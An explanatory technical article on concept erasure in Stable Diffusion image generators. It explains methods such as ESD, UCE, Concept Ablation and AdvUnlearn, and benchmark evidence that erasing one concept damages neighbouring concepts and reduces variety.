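# How diffusion-model unlearning fails: damage to neighbouring concepts and loss of variety

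## What is concept unlearning, and what are its two failures?

Concept unlearning, or concept erasure, means editing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing one chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a cartoon character, a celebrity's likeness or nudity. The edit should not affect anything else the model can draw. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose code and weights anyone can download. Vincent van Gogh's style is a frequent test case.

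An unlearning edit can fail to remove the target concept. It can also remove the target but damage the model in two other ways. In collateral damage, benign concepts close to the target get worse. For example, a model edited to forget Van Gogh may no longer produce a convincing Impressionist harbour. In mode collapse, the model still produces acceptable pictures, but only a few kinds of them.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

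A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed process that adds noise to real images until only noise remains, and a learned process that reverses it. In the learned process, coarse structure appears early and fine detail late.

Stable Diffusion follows a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed to save computation. An encoder first compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. Diffusion takes place on latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. To train the network, one takes the latent $z_0$ of a real image, draws random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them:

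$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the mixture is almost pure noise at late steps. The network takes the mixture $z_t$, the step number and the caption $y$, and predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)$. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise.

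The same network supplies a second quantity, the score: the gradient of the log-probability, or in plainer terms the direction in which a noisy image would have to move to become more probable. The two differ only by a known factor:

$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p_t(z_t\mid y) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains the link by starting from a single clean image. Noisy copies of that image form a Gaussian cloud around it, and the noise in each copy, with its sign reversed, points back towards the centre, where the cloud is densest. In use, the network doesn't have the clean image. Under a squared-error loss, its best guess is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and that average yields the score of the whole noisy distribution.

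Much of concept unlearning depends on this equivalence. Multiplying or dividing probabilities corresponds to adding or subtracting scores, so someone who wants to make a kind of image rarer can do so by adding or subtracting noise predictions. This arithmetic is exact only for true scores, and Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that an unconstrained neural network may output directions that are not the gradient of any probability.

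The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention. Stable Diffusion first turns the prompt into a list of vectors using the text encoder from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. CLIP maps both into one shared space and compares the angle between them. In each cross-attention layer, every location in the half-finished image produces a query, and every piece of the prompt produces a key and a value. The location then receives an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches its query. According to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Stable Diffusion's denoising network has such layers at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) maps these weights for Imagen, a Google image generator, and the maps tie each word, such as "bear" or "bird", to particular parts of the picture.

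A diffusion model can draw a concept that the prompt does not name. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, through which parts of the image exchange information, contributed car features with or without the word. Editing only cross-attention may therefore disconnect a concept's name from its appearance while leaving the appearance available in other layers.

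Most users also turn up the influence of the prompt when they generate, by a technique that Ho and Salimans introduced under the name classifier-free guidance. During training, the code blanks out a random share of the captions, so that one network can predict noise both with a prompt and without. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

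This roughly multiplies $p(z_t\mid y)$ by $p(y\mid z_t)^{\alpha-1}$, which gives more weight to images that clearly fit the prompt and less to borderline ones.

Guidance reduces variety. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three Gaussian clouds, one per class. As guidance of this form strengthens, each cloud moves away from the others and concentrates most of its mass in a smaller region. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same tendency in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 typically lowered two measures of variety. The variety of a prompt's images therefore depends on a user-chosen setting even before unlearning, and a fair comparison of a model before and after unlearning has to hold that setting fixed.

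### Why anyone edits a finished model

Some reasons for unlearning a concept are legal. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, and a model that can draw a private person on request may conflict with that right. Copyright and trademark holders also object to imitation. Gandikota and colleagues report that users could mimic a living artist's work with prompts of the form "art in the style of" that artist, and that several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. The other common motive is safety, especially preventing sexually explicit output.

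Simpler fixes are easy to disable once the weights are public. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a filter that censored explicit images, but anyone running the code could switch it off. Users can also switch off methods that steer the sampler away from a concept during generation. Editing the weights avoids this problem because the change is part of the model that users download.

The ideal way to remove a concept is to retrain the model without the unwanted material. The literature calls the result a retain-only model. It lacks the target concept because no training image showed it, and the rest of its range is intact. But retraining takes a great deal of compute. Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best-known attempt at something similar, was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours according to Gandikota and colleagues. They tested it on a benchmark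 of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 417 of its images, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Users also reported that the filtering might have hurt image quality.

That result reflects filtering as much as retraining, because a retain-only model can still learn a concept from examples the filter missed. Styles are even harder to filter out. Van Gogh's style appears in museum photographs, posters, imitations and phone cases, and Gandikota and colleagues note that such a concept may come from a large and unknown part of the training set. Even researchers who treat the retain-only model as the standard tend to use a substitute. George, Murata and colleagues (2026) call it the gold standard in *TILDE*, but for their comparisons they took Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could already imitate Van Gogh, and fine-tuned it on a collection of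 stylised images with one style left out.

Unlearning approximates retraining without the concept, using less compute. It usually means fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that often changes only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small add-on to it, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an add-on of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. George and colleagues attach rank-8 add-ons to the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and removing one concept takes them three to five hours on a single GPU. The add-on is small, but it is active for every prompt, so changes made to remove "Van Gogh" also apply when somebody types "Monet".

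### What a good edit has to achieve

George and colleagues set three requirements for an edited model. First, it should give low probability to images that show the target concept. Second, it should behave much as it did before on benign prompts close in meaning to the target, where damage is most likely. Third, away from the target, it should keep the original distribution of images, or the one a retain-only model would give, for each prompt and not just on average over a large pool.

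These demands overlap, since a model that kept the full distribution for every benign prompt would also preserve the neighbouring concepts. The separate demand about neighbours is still useful in practice because no edit preserves everything exactly, and a pooled average can be good even when one small group of neighbours is badly damaged. To choose neighbours, George and colleagues prompted a language model for concepts entangled with each target. It returned Squirtle and Charmander, two other Pokémon, for Pikachu, and Impressionism for Van Gogh.

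### Two ways of editing

Direct suppression pushes the model's predictions away from the target concept. The standard example is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, which needs only the concept's name and no new images. To erase "Van Gogh", a frozen copy of the model predicts the noise with and without that prompt. The difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and a second copy is trained to shift the image the opposite way when given the same prompt. This has the effect of reversing the sign of guidance, but the change is permanent because it is stored in the weights. Other methods redirect the target's prompts to a chosen replacement, called an anchor, so that "Van Gogh" produces, for example, an ordinary painting.

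In reward-based optimisation, the editor defines a forgetting reward, which gives each finished image a single number that is higher when the target is less visible. For Van Gogh, it could be the negative of the CLIP match between the image and the words "Van Gogh style". The model generates images, the reward function scores them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average score. George and colleagues place two general tools for tuning diffusion models in this family: DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning, and DRaFT, which passes the gradient of the reward back through the denoising steps. The basic objective includes only the average score, so a model that draws the same Van Gogh-free picture a thousand times can score as well as one that draws a thousand different ones.

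Ordinary diffusion training gives some protection against loss of variety. Rombach and colleagues wrote that diffusion models, being likelihood-based, do not show the mode collapse familiar from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. The noise-prediction loss covers every image in the training set, so a model that ignored most of them would have a higher loss. When an editor replaces this loss with a reward, that reason to expect variety no longer applies.

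### The two failures, and why they are separate

Suppose someone removes Van Gogh's style from a model by direct suppression. The prompt "a wheat field in the style of Van Gogh" now produces a plain wheat field, as intended. If "an Impressionist painting of a harbour" also comes out flat and smooth, the edit has removed Impressionism too. Gandikota and colleagues saw a similar effect in one variant of their method. Fine-tuning the layers outside cross-attention removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from images in the styles of many other artists, while fine-tuning cross-attention alone interfered only slightly with other styles.

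Suppose someone removes Van Gogh by training a model to maximise a forgetting reward, and the training finds one kind of picture that scores very well, perhaps a softly lit photograph of a meadow. In the worst case, the model then produces nearly the same meadow for every prompt, whether the user asks for the harbour, a portrait or a bowl of fruit.

A little notation keeps the failures apart. For a benign prompt $y$, let $A_y$ be the set of images that show what the prompt asks for. Then for any image $x$ in that set,

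$$p(x\mid y) = p(A_y\mid y)\; p(x\mid y, A_y)$$

The factor $p(A_y\mid y)$ is the probability that an image matches the prompt. Collateral damage lowers it, most of all for neighbouring concepts. The factor $p(x\mid y,A_y)$ is the distribution of the images that do match, and mode collapse narrows it. An edit can change either factor without changing the other. Suppose a user asks an edited model for a hundred Impressionist harbours. If the model returns a hundred varied photographs of harbours, it has lost Impressionism but kept its variety. With mode collapse alone, it would return a hundred harbours in the correct style, all with the same two boats under the same orange sun.

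The meadow is an extreme case of both failures, since a picture of a meadow does not show a harbour either. A drop in accuracy on benign prompts can therefore come from either failure, and we can only establish a collapse by checking how much the images differ from one another.

The explicit pairing of the two failures comes from *TILDE*, published by George and colleagues in July 2026, which proposes reweighting the model's original distribution to avoid both. Its opening figure compares removing Van Gogh by direct suppression with removing it by reward maximisation. Half of the figure shows generated images, and the other half is a schematic of the regions of possible output. In the schematic, suppression damages the benign regions near the target, while reward maximisation concentrates outputs in a few safe regions. The schematic illustrates the claim but contains no measurements. The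 evidence cited in the paper's introduction is also uneven. For damage to neighbours, it cites a study of concept erasure by Ibtihel Amara and colleagues, but for loss of variety, it cites work by Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues on fine-tuning diffusion models with rewards in general.

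## How does direct suppression work, and why does it reach neighbouring concepts?

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the standard method of direct suppression, starts from a division. Gandikota and colleagues take the original model's probability for each image $x$ and divide it by the probability that the image shows the concept $c$, raised to a power $\eta$ that sets the strength of the edit:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

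An obvious Van Gogh becomes rarer, and an image with no trace of him becomes more common. But the division has no threshold, so images with weak traces lose probability too. For example, $p(c\mid x)$ might be 0.9 for a pastiche of *The Starry Night*, 0.2 for a landscape with slightly swirling clouds, and 0.01 for a passport photograph. With $\eta = 1$, the pastiche becomes 90 times rarer relative to the photograph, and the landscape 20 times rarer. With $\eta = 3$, the landscape becomes 8,000 times rarer relative to the photograph.

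### From the division to a training target

A diffusion model works with noise predictions, so ESD has to translate the division into those terms. Bayes' rule gives $p(c\mid x) = p(x\mid c)\,p(c)/p(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes the constant $p(c)$ and leaves

$$\nabla\log p_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla\log p(x) - \eta\,[\nabla\log p(x\mid c) - \nabla\log p(x)]$$

Every term on the right is a score, and a score differs from a noise prediction only by a known factor. The training target is therefore

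$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*(z_t,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon^*(z_t,t)]$$

where the star marks a frozen copy of the original model. At each training step, the trainable copy generates a partly denoised latent from the prompt "Van Gogh", the frozen copy supplies the two predictions that make up the target, and a gradient step moves the trainable copy's own prediction towards it. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. At $\eta = 1$, the target lies as far from the promptless prediction as the original "Van Gogh" prediction did, on the opposite side.

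Under Bayes' rule, anything that the prompt makes more likely counts as a trace of the concept. "Van Gogh" probably makes sunflowers, wheat fields and thick, curving brushstrokes more likely, and other painters used all of these. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified the bracketed difference tenfold and decoded it into an image, the result showed recognisable styles and attributes. Subtracting the difference removes them all together, including any that neighbouring concepts share.

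The division describes the model's whole output, but the training loss contains only the target's own prompt, in this case "Van Gogh". The loss has no term that suppresses or preserves "Monet", so any change to Monet comes from the same weights processing both names. *CRCE* (2025) says ESD's key limitation is that it removes the target without considering related concepts.

The target also doesn't specify a replacement for the erased concept. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated and also disturbs the layout and meaning of images that have nothing to do with that concept.

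### Which weights change

ESD has two versions, which share this target but train different parts of the denoising network, the U-Net. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and ESD-u trains the rest. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for a named artist, since its effect depends mostly on the name appearing in the prompt, and ESD-u for nudity, because many prompts that produce nude images never mention it. On the benchmark of inappropriate prompts described earlier, ESD-u cut images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

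The same independence from the prompt explains why ESD-u also removed traits of Van Gogh from other painters' styles. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that tuning parameters outside cross-attention can significantly degrade the remaining concepts, and it mainly uses ESD-x in its comparisons. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) also mainly uses ESD-x, with a guidance strength of 1.

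Raising $\eta$ also widens the effect. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at three strengths, then generated 1,000 images for each of ten ordinary object classes, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. At $\eta = 1$, the edit removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on the objects by 7%. At $\eta = 3$, it removed 88% and lowered accuracy by 14%, and at $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. Going from 3 to 10 removed four more percentage points of nudity cases and more than doubled the loss of accuracy. Golf balls are not closely related to nudity, so strong suppression can evidently reach well beyond the concepts closest to the target.

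### Gradient ascent and limits on where it acts

Unlike ESD, gradient ascent, an older and cruder technique, has no fixed target. Ordinary training lowers the model's error on a set of images towards a minimum of zero, whereas gradient ascent raises the error on images of the unwanted concept. That error can grow without limit, so the objective doesn't define when the model has forgotten enough.

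Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested a restrained version of direct suppression as a baseline. Its loss stops rewarding a larger error once the error reaches 1, and it penalises distance from the original weights. With longer training, the model still began to produce noisy images, and concepts around the target deteriorated. When they removed R2-D2 this way, images of BB-8, a related *Star Wars* robot, resembled the original model's less closely than they did under their own method.

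The most severe examples come from small models. *UNO* (2025) applies ascent to a generator of handwritten digits to remove the digit 1. After 49 updates, the generator no longer produced 1s or any other digit. Alternating ascent on the 1s with ordinary descent on the remaining digits had the same result at the same learning rate.

In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested several older unlearning methods by trying to remove aeroplanes from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Gradient ascent also damaged the model's images of cars, birds and other classes, while the model could still generate aeroplanes after fine-tuning on the remaining images. A model retrained without aeroplanes generated unrelated images when asked for one, and its images of the other classes kept their quality.

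Their own method, saliency unlearning (SalUn), restricts where the edit can act. It first computes how strongly each weight affects the model's error on the unwanted images. Weights at or above the median may change and the others stay frozen, so by default about half the model remains editable:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\big(|\nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta_o)| \ge \gamma\big)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the error on the unwanted images, $\theta_o$ the original weights and $\gamma$ the median gradient size. SalUn uses the gradient only to choose which weights to change. It then trains the model to treat the unwanted prompt like the prompt for another concept, while a second term applies ordinary diffusion training to the remaining data.

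The choice of weights matters. When Fan and colleagues replaced the mask with a random one, the model sometimes produced noise for "airplane" and drew other classes less well. But the mask ranks weights only by their importance to the target. A weight that is important for both Van Gogh and Monet stays editable, and changing such weights is how Monet would be damaged. Only the second term can protect Monet, and only if the remaining data include his work.

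### Redirecting prompts to an anchor

Kumari and colleagues responded to the failure of ascent by choosing what the model should draw instead. Their method, Concept Ablation, replaces "Grumpy Cat", an internet celebrity, with the anchor "cat", and "Van Gogh" with generic painting. The aim is to make the images for the target's prompts follow the same distribution as the images for the anchor's prompts. They measure the gap by KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another. For diffusion models, closing that gap comes down to matching noise predictions:

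$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,a) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert\,\big]$$

where $a$ is the anchor prompt, $c$ the target prompt and $w_t$ a weight for each step. Training holds the anchor prediction constant within each update, so that the target moves to the anchor and the anchor does not come to meet it.

The training data for Grumpy Cat consisted of 1,000 images generated from 200 ChatGPT prompts about cats, with "Grumpy" then inserted into the prompts. In about five minutes of training, the model learns to make the same prediction for "photo of a Grumpy Cat" as for "photo of a cat". The main advantage over gradient ascent is that once the two predictions agree, the loss is zero and the weights stop changing.

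Even with an anchor, the edit can affect other concepts. The target's name may contain the anchor's, as "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat", and training on the longer phrase can then change how the model handles the shorter one. Kumari and colleagues add ordinary training on cat images with cat prompts to counter this. That training doesn't protect neighbours that are neither target nor anchor. After ablating Van Gogh, Kumari and colleagues sometimes saw a slight degradation in Monet, and *All but One* also makes the general criticism that the effect leaks to nearby concepts.

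The choice of training images also affects the result. Concept Ablation computes its loss on noisy pictures of the anchor. Kumari and colleagues also tried noisy pictures of the target, which roughly corresponds to reversing the KL divergence. This version did marginally better on styles but worse on objects and characters, where surrounding concepts scored lower.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, redirect prompts without any training. Their method, UCE, changes only the matrices that turn text vectors into the keys and values of cross-attention. These operations are linear, so the best new matrix $W$ has an exact formula. It minimises

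$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,a_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum covers the concepts to edit and gives each target vector $c_i$ the output that its anchor $a_i$ used to have. For example, "art" can be the anchor for erasing the style of the artist Kelly McKernan. The second sum covers a preserve list of concepts whose outputs should not change. The calculation takes less than a minute and uses no images.

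The preserve list addresses a weakness in TIME, an earlier formula that UCE generalises. TIME penalises large changes to the matrix equally in every direction, and Gandikota and colleagues warn that editing "doctor" to produce more women could also alter "teacher". UCE reduces that risk for the concepts on the list. However, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says closed-form edits vary in how well they isolate a target without harming unrelated features.

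### Why similar text vectors move together

A small calculation shows why "teacher" might follow "doctor". Let a matrix turn text vectors into outputs, and let $c$ be the target's vector, with length 1. We want to shift the target's output by $d$ while changing the matrix as little as possible, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The smallest such change is

$$\Delta W = d\,c^{\top}$$

Now take a neighbour with vector $n$, also of length 1. Its output moves by

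$$\Delta W\,n = d\,(c^{\top}n) = d\cos(c,n)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A neighbour at cosine 0.8 therefore receives 80% of the target's shift, while a distant concept at cosine 0.1 receives 10%. TIME's formula gives the same proportions when it edits a single concept, whatever the strength of its penalty on large changes, because the penalty shrinks both shifts equally.

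The obvious remedy is to require that $n$ stay exactly where it was. The smallest edit then becomes

$$\Delta W = d\,\frac{(c - \cos(c,n)\,n)^{\top}}{1-\cos^2(c,n)}$$

and its size grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\cos^2(c,n)}$. At cosine 0.8 that factor is 1.67. The closer the neighbour, the larger the edit needed to spare it:

| Cosine between target and neighbour | Neighbour's shift if left unprotected | Size of the edit if the neighbour must stay fixed |
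|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% of the target's | 1.01 times the smallest edit |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.15 times |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.67 times |
| 0.95 | 95% | 3.20 times |

The larger edit needed to protect a neighbour can pass damage on to concepts that aren't on the preserve list. Suppose the protected neighbour has cosine 0.8 with the target, and a third concept has cosine 0.5 with the target and 0 with the neighbour. The smallest edit moves the third concept by 50% of $d$. An edit that also holds the neighbour still moves it by 139%, which is further than the target moves. Some other concepts move less when the neighbour is protected. One with cosine 0.5 to the target and 0.7 to the neighbour goes from 50% to 17%, in the opposite direction.

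This calculation explains only why, in a linear layer in isolation, an edit that changes the output for one input also changes it for similar inputs. In a whole network, a prompt consists of several vectors, attention weights them nonlinearly, and dozens of later layers can amplify or cancel a shift. A large change in one matrix may therefore have no visible effect on the picture.

The same thing can happen in layers that don't receive the text, because the concept of Van Gogh isn't stored in a separate block of weights. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives the distributed nature of concept representations as one reason why directly editing all the parameters is usually infeasible and why practical methods edit only a few matrices. This limits the number of routes by which an edit can spread, but it doesn't separate the concepts within those matrices, since every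 prompt passes through them.

### Forget data and retain data overlap

Even if each concept had its own weights, suppression might still aim at the wrong result, because the material to forget and the material to keep have much in common. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) study this problem in gradient-ascent methods. They study removing particular training examples from classifiers, and say only that they believe some results may extend to concepts.

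Their simplest case removes a random sample $F$ of the training data. A model retrained without those examples has never seen them, so for that model they are like any other new data. Its accuracy on them should match its accuracy on a test set:

$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_{F}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-2|F|\varepsilon^2)$$

With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. A good classifier should therefore still classify most of the forgotten examples correctly. Ascent lowers the model's accuracy on those examples, which moves it away from the retrained model and also lowers its accuracy on new data.

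Mavrothalassitis and colleagues then study logistic regression, a simple classifier whose weights they can solve for. They compare the original weight, learned from all the data, with the retrained weight, learned from the retained data alone, and the unlearned weight, which results from gradient descent on the retained data while ascending on the rest. When the forgotten and retained examples share a feature, there is a range of forget-set sizes for which the retrained and unlearned weights lie on opposite sides of the original. Each step of unlearning then takes the model further from the retrained solution, so leaving the model alone would have been better.

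Further training on the retained data may not repair the harm. In a toy problem with 14 data points, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues try to unlearn two of four identical points. Retraining without them keeps the original decision boundary, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. Gradient ascent on the two unwanted points cancels the influence of the two identical points that should be retained. A different boundary then appears best, although it classifies only 10 of the 12 correctly, and a model that settles there can remain stuck.

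They also ran gradient ascent on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. A few runs on a forget set of just ten random images looked successful, but finding them required knowing the right learning rate and when to stop.

The overlap carries over to Van Gogh, though the first result doesn't carry over directly because his paintings are not a random sample. A model that had never seen a Van Gogh would still have learned thick paint and strong yellows from other painters, and it would probably predict the noise in a noisy Van Gogh fairly well. Ascent pushes the error far above that level, and a model can get there by becoming worse at thick paint and strong yellows. ESD has a milder version of this problem. Given an unfamiliar name, a retain-only model would presumably draw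 something generic, whereas ESD's target lies beyond the generic prediction, in the direction away from Van Gogh.

### Hardening widens the suppressed region

An edited model may no longer produce Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him, but still produce it from an unusual wording. Some methods therefore suppress the concept for such wordings too, so the edit has to cover more prompts. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, AdvUnlearn. It alternates between searching for wordings that still bring the concept back and editing the model to suppress them.

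Each round adds prompts to the suppressed set, and these prompts may look very different from the concept's name. In the linear example, the edit now has to move many vectors instead of one, so benign concepts are more likely to lie close to at least one of them.

Zhang and colleagues measured how removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 affected image quality. They used FID, which compares a large pool of generated images with real ones and is lower when the two pools are more alike. The original model scored 16.7 and plain ESD 18.18. Adding the two-player training to ESD cut the success rate of a strong test attack from 73% to 43%, but raised FID to 26.48. Because FID is calculated over the whole pool, the increase shows a broad loss of quality but not how much of it affected neighbouring concepts.

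Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to ESD's objective, which concentrates on the unwanted concept and has no means of preserving quality under the added pressure of hardening. AdvUnlearn therefore includes a retain term, which penalises any difference between the edited and original models' noise predictions on a chosen set of ordinary prompts. It also edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net, which they found gave a better balance between robustness and image quality.

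Related methods make similar additions to limit how far suppression spreads beyond the target concept. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* describes Receler as combining adversarial prompts with a term that keeps the erasure local to the concept. STEREO first collects wordings that recover the concept, then erases them in a single round of fine-tuning that uses an anchor to limit the harm to other outputs.

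### How the choice of loss changes the spread

Most of the methods above minimise the squared difference between two noise predictions. Squared error corresponds to the KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions, and KL is one of a large family of measures called f-divergences. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) derives equally simple losses from two other members of the family, the squared Hellinger distance and the chi-squared divergence.

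All three losses reach their minimum at the same place, where the target's prediction equals the anchor's. They differ in how hard they push on the way. If $M$ is the squared difference for one training example, the gradients are

$$\nabla M \;\;(\text{KL}), \qquad e^{-M}\,\nabla M \;\;(\text{Hellinger}), \qquad e^{M}\,\nabla M \;\;(\text{chi-squared})$$

When $M$ is 0.1, the Hellinger and chi-squared gradients each differ from the KL gradient by only about 10%. When $M$ is 2, the Hellinger gradient is about 14% of the KL gradient, and the chi-squared gradient is more than seven times as large as the KL gradient. Compared with KL, Hellinger therefore shrinks updates most where the target and anchor disagree most. Lowering the learning rate would instead shrink the updates for every example in a batch by the same factor.

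Gradient sizes during training followed this order. In one run, training with squared error produced badly degraded images for a while before recovering, while training with Hellinger stayed stable throughout.

Novello and colleagues erased Salvador Dalí from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to compare how well squared error and the gentler Hellinger loss preserve other concepts. They trained for 2,000 steps, with a broader category as the anchor. They report CLIP accuracy, which Kumari and colleagues define as the share of images that CLIP matches to the concept and not to the anchor. For Grumpy Cat, squared error lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.73, while Hellinger left it at 1.00. For Snoopy, accuracy was 0.67 with squared error and 1.00 with Hellinger. Hellinger did almost nothing more to protect Van Gogh, the only other painter in the comparison and the concept closest to Dalí. Accuracy there fell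 from 1.00 to 0.50 with squared error and to 0.53 with Hellinger.

Hellinger can also erase less than squared error. When the target was Grumpy Cat, CLIP still recognised the cat in 70% of images under Hellinger, against 53% under squared error. Hellinger does not always improve retention either, although the paper describes it as consistently better. In a separate test that erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the concepts meant to survive scored 0.78 under both Hellinger and Concept Ablation, which uses squared error, and 0.76 under chi-squared.

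## How much damage to neighbouring concepts has been measured?

Papers that introduce an unlearning method usually check only a few concepts that weren't removed, so they can't show how common collateral damage is. Benchmarks test several methods on the same, larger set of concepts. EraseBench is the benchmark that focuses most directly on neighbouring concepts. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used it to test versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that each had one concept removed, prompting each edited model for images of related concepts.

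The comparison covered ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn, Receler and MACE. Receler inserts small trainable "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers. MACE trains a low-rank add-on for each target and merges the add-ons into the model with a closed-form solution.

### What EraseBench tests

To find neighbours of each target concept, Amara and colleagues asked a language model for paraphrases, which the edit should also remove, and similar concepts, which it should leave intact. For "cat", the paraphrases include "kitten" and "tabby", and the similar concepts are tiger, cheetah, lynx and panther. People then checked the list and dropped concepts that existing models drew poorly, leaving more than 100.

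The neighbours are related to their targets in four ways. Some look like the target, such as tiger for cat. Some are artists with a similar style, such as Paul Cézanne for Van Gogh. A "subset-superset" group contains members of the same broader category, such as guppy for goldfish. A "binomial" group contains things that people often mention together, such as lock and key.

Each concept has more than ten prompts, from "a tiger" to a full description of a scene, and each prompt yields ten images. CLIP then acts as a classifier, and accuracy is the percentage of images in which it recognises the requested concept. These are the averages for objects and artists:

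| Method | Target objects | Similar objects | Target artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

Four of the five methods lowered accuracy on similar objects by about 20 percentage points. The damage was worse for artists, and accuracy on similar artists fell by two thirds after Receler removed one artist. UCE did the least damage in both groups, but CLIP still recognised the target object in 42% of the images generated after UCE was applied.

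Receler also reduced accuracy on neighbours from 92.1% to 36.7% in the subset-superset group and from 88.5% to 57.5% in the binomial group. Removing "lock" with Receler cut accuracy on "key" from 0.98 to 0.30, and MACE cut it to 0.50. Locks and keys look nothing alike, so damage can evidently follow associations between words as well as visual resemblance. Some pairs were less affected. Removing "cup" lowered accuracy on "saucer" from 0.87 to between 0.68 and 0.80, depending on the method.

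### What happens when a model forgets cats

The results for "cat" show how unevenly the damage falls:

| Method | Cat | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | Hot air balloon | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Receler | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
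| MACE | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five methods damaged at least two of the three wild cat concepts, while balloons and houses stayed perfect. The damage was clearly greater for related concepts, but the test included only two unrelated ones, both easy to draw, so it doesn't show how quickly damage fades as concepts become less similar to the erased one.

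Receler removed the concept "cat" most thoroughly but also did the most damage to the other cats. MACE reduced "cat" almost as far, to 0.07, yet kept tiger at 0.86, compared with 0.27 for Receler. AdvUnlearn was better than UCE at both removing "cat" and preserving all three wild cats, but the paraphrase "kitten" still scored 0.87 with AdvUnlearn.

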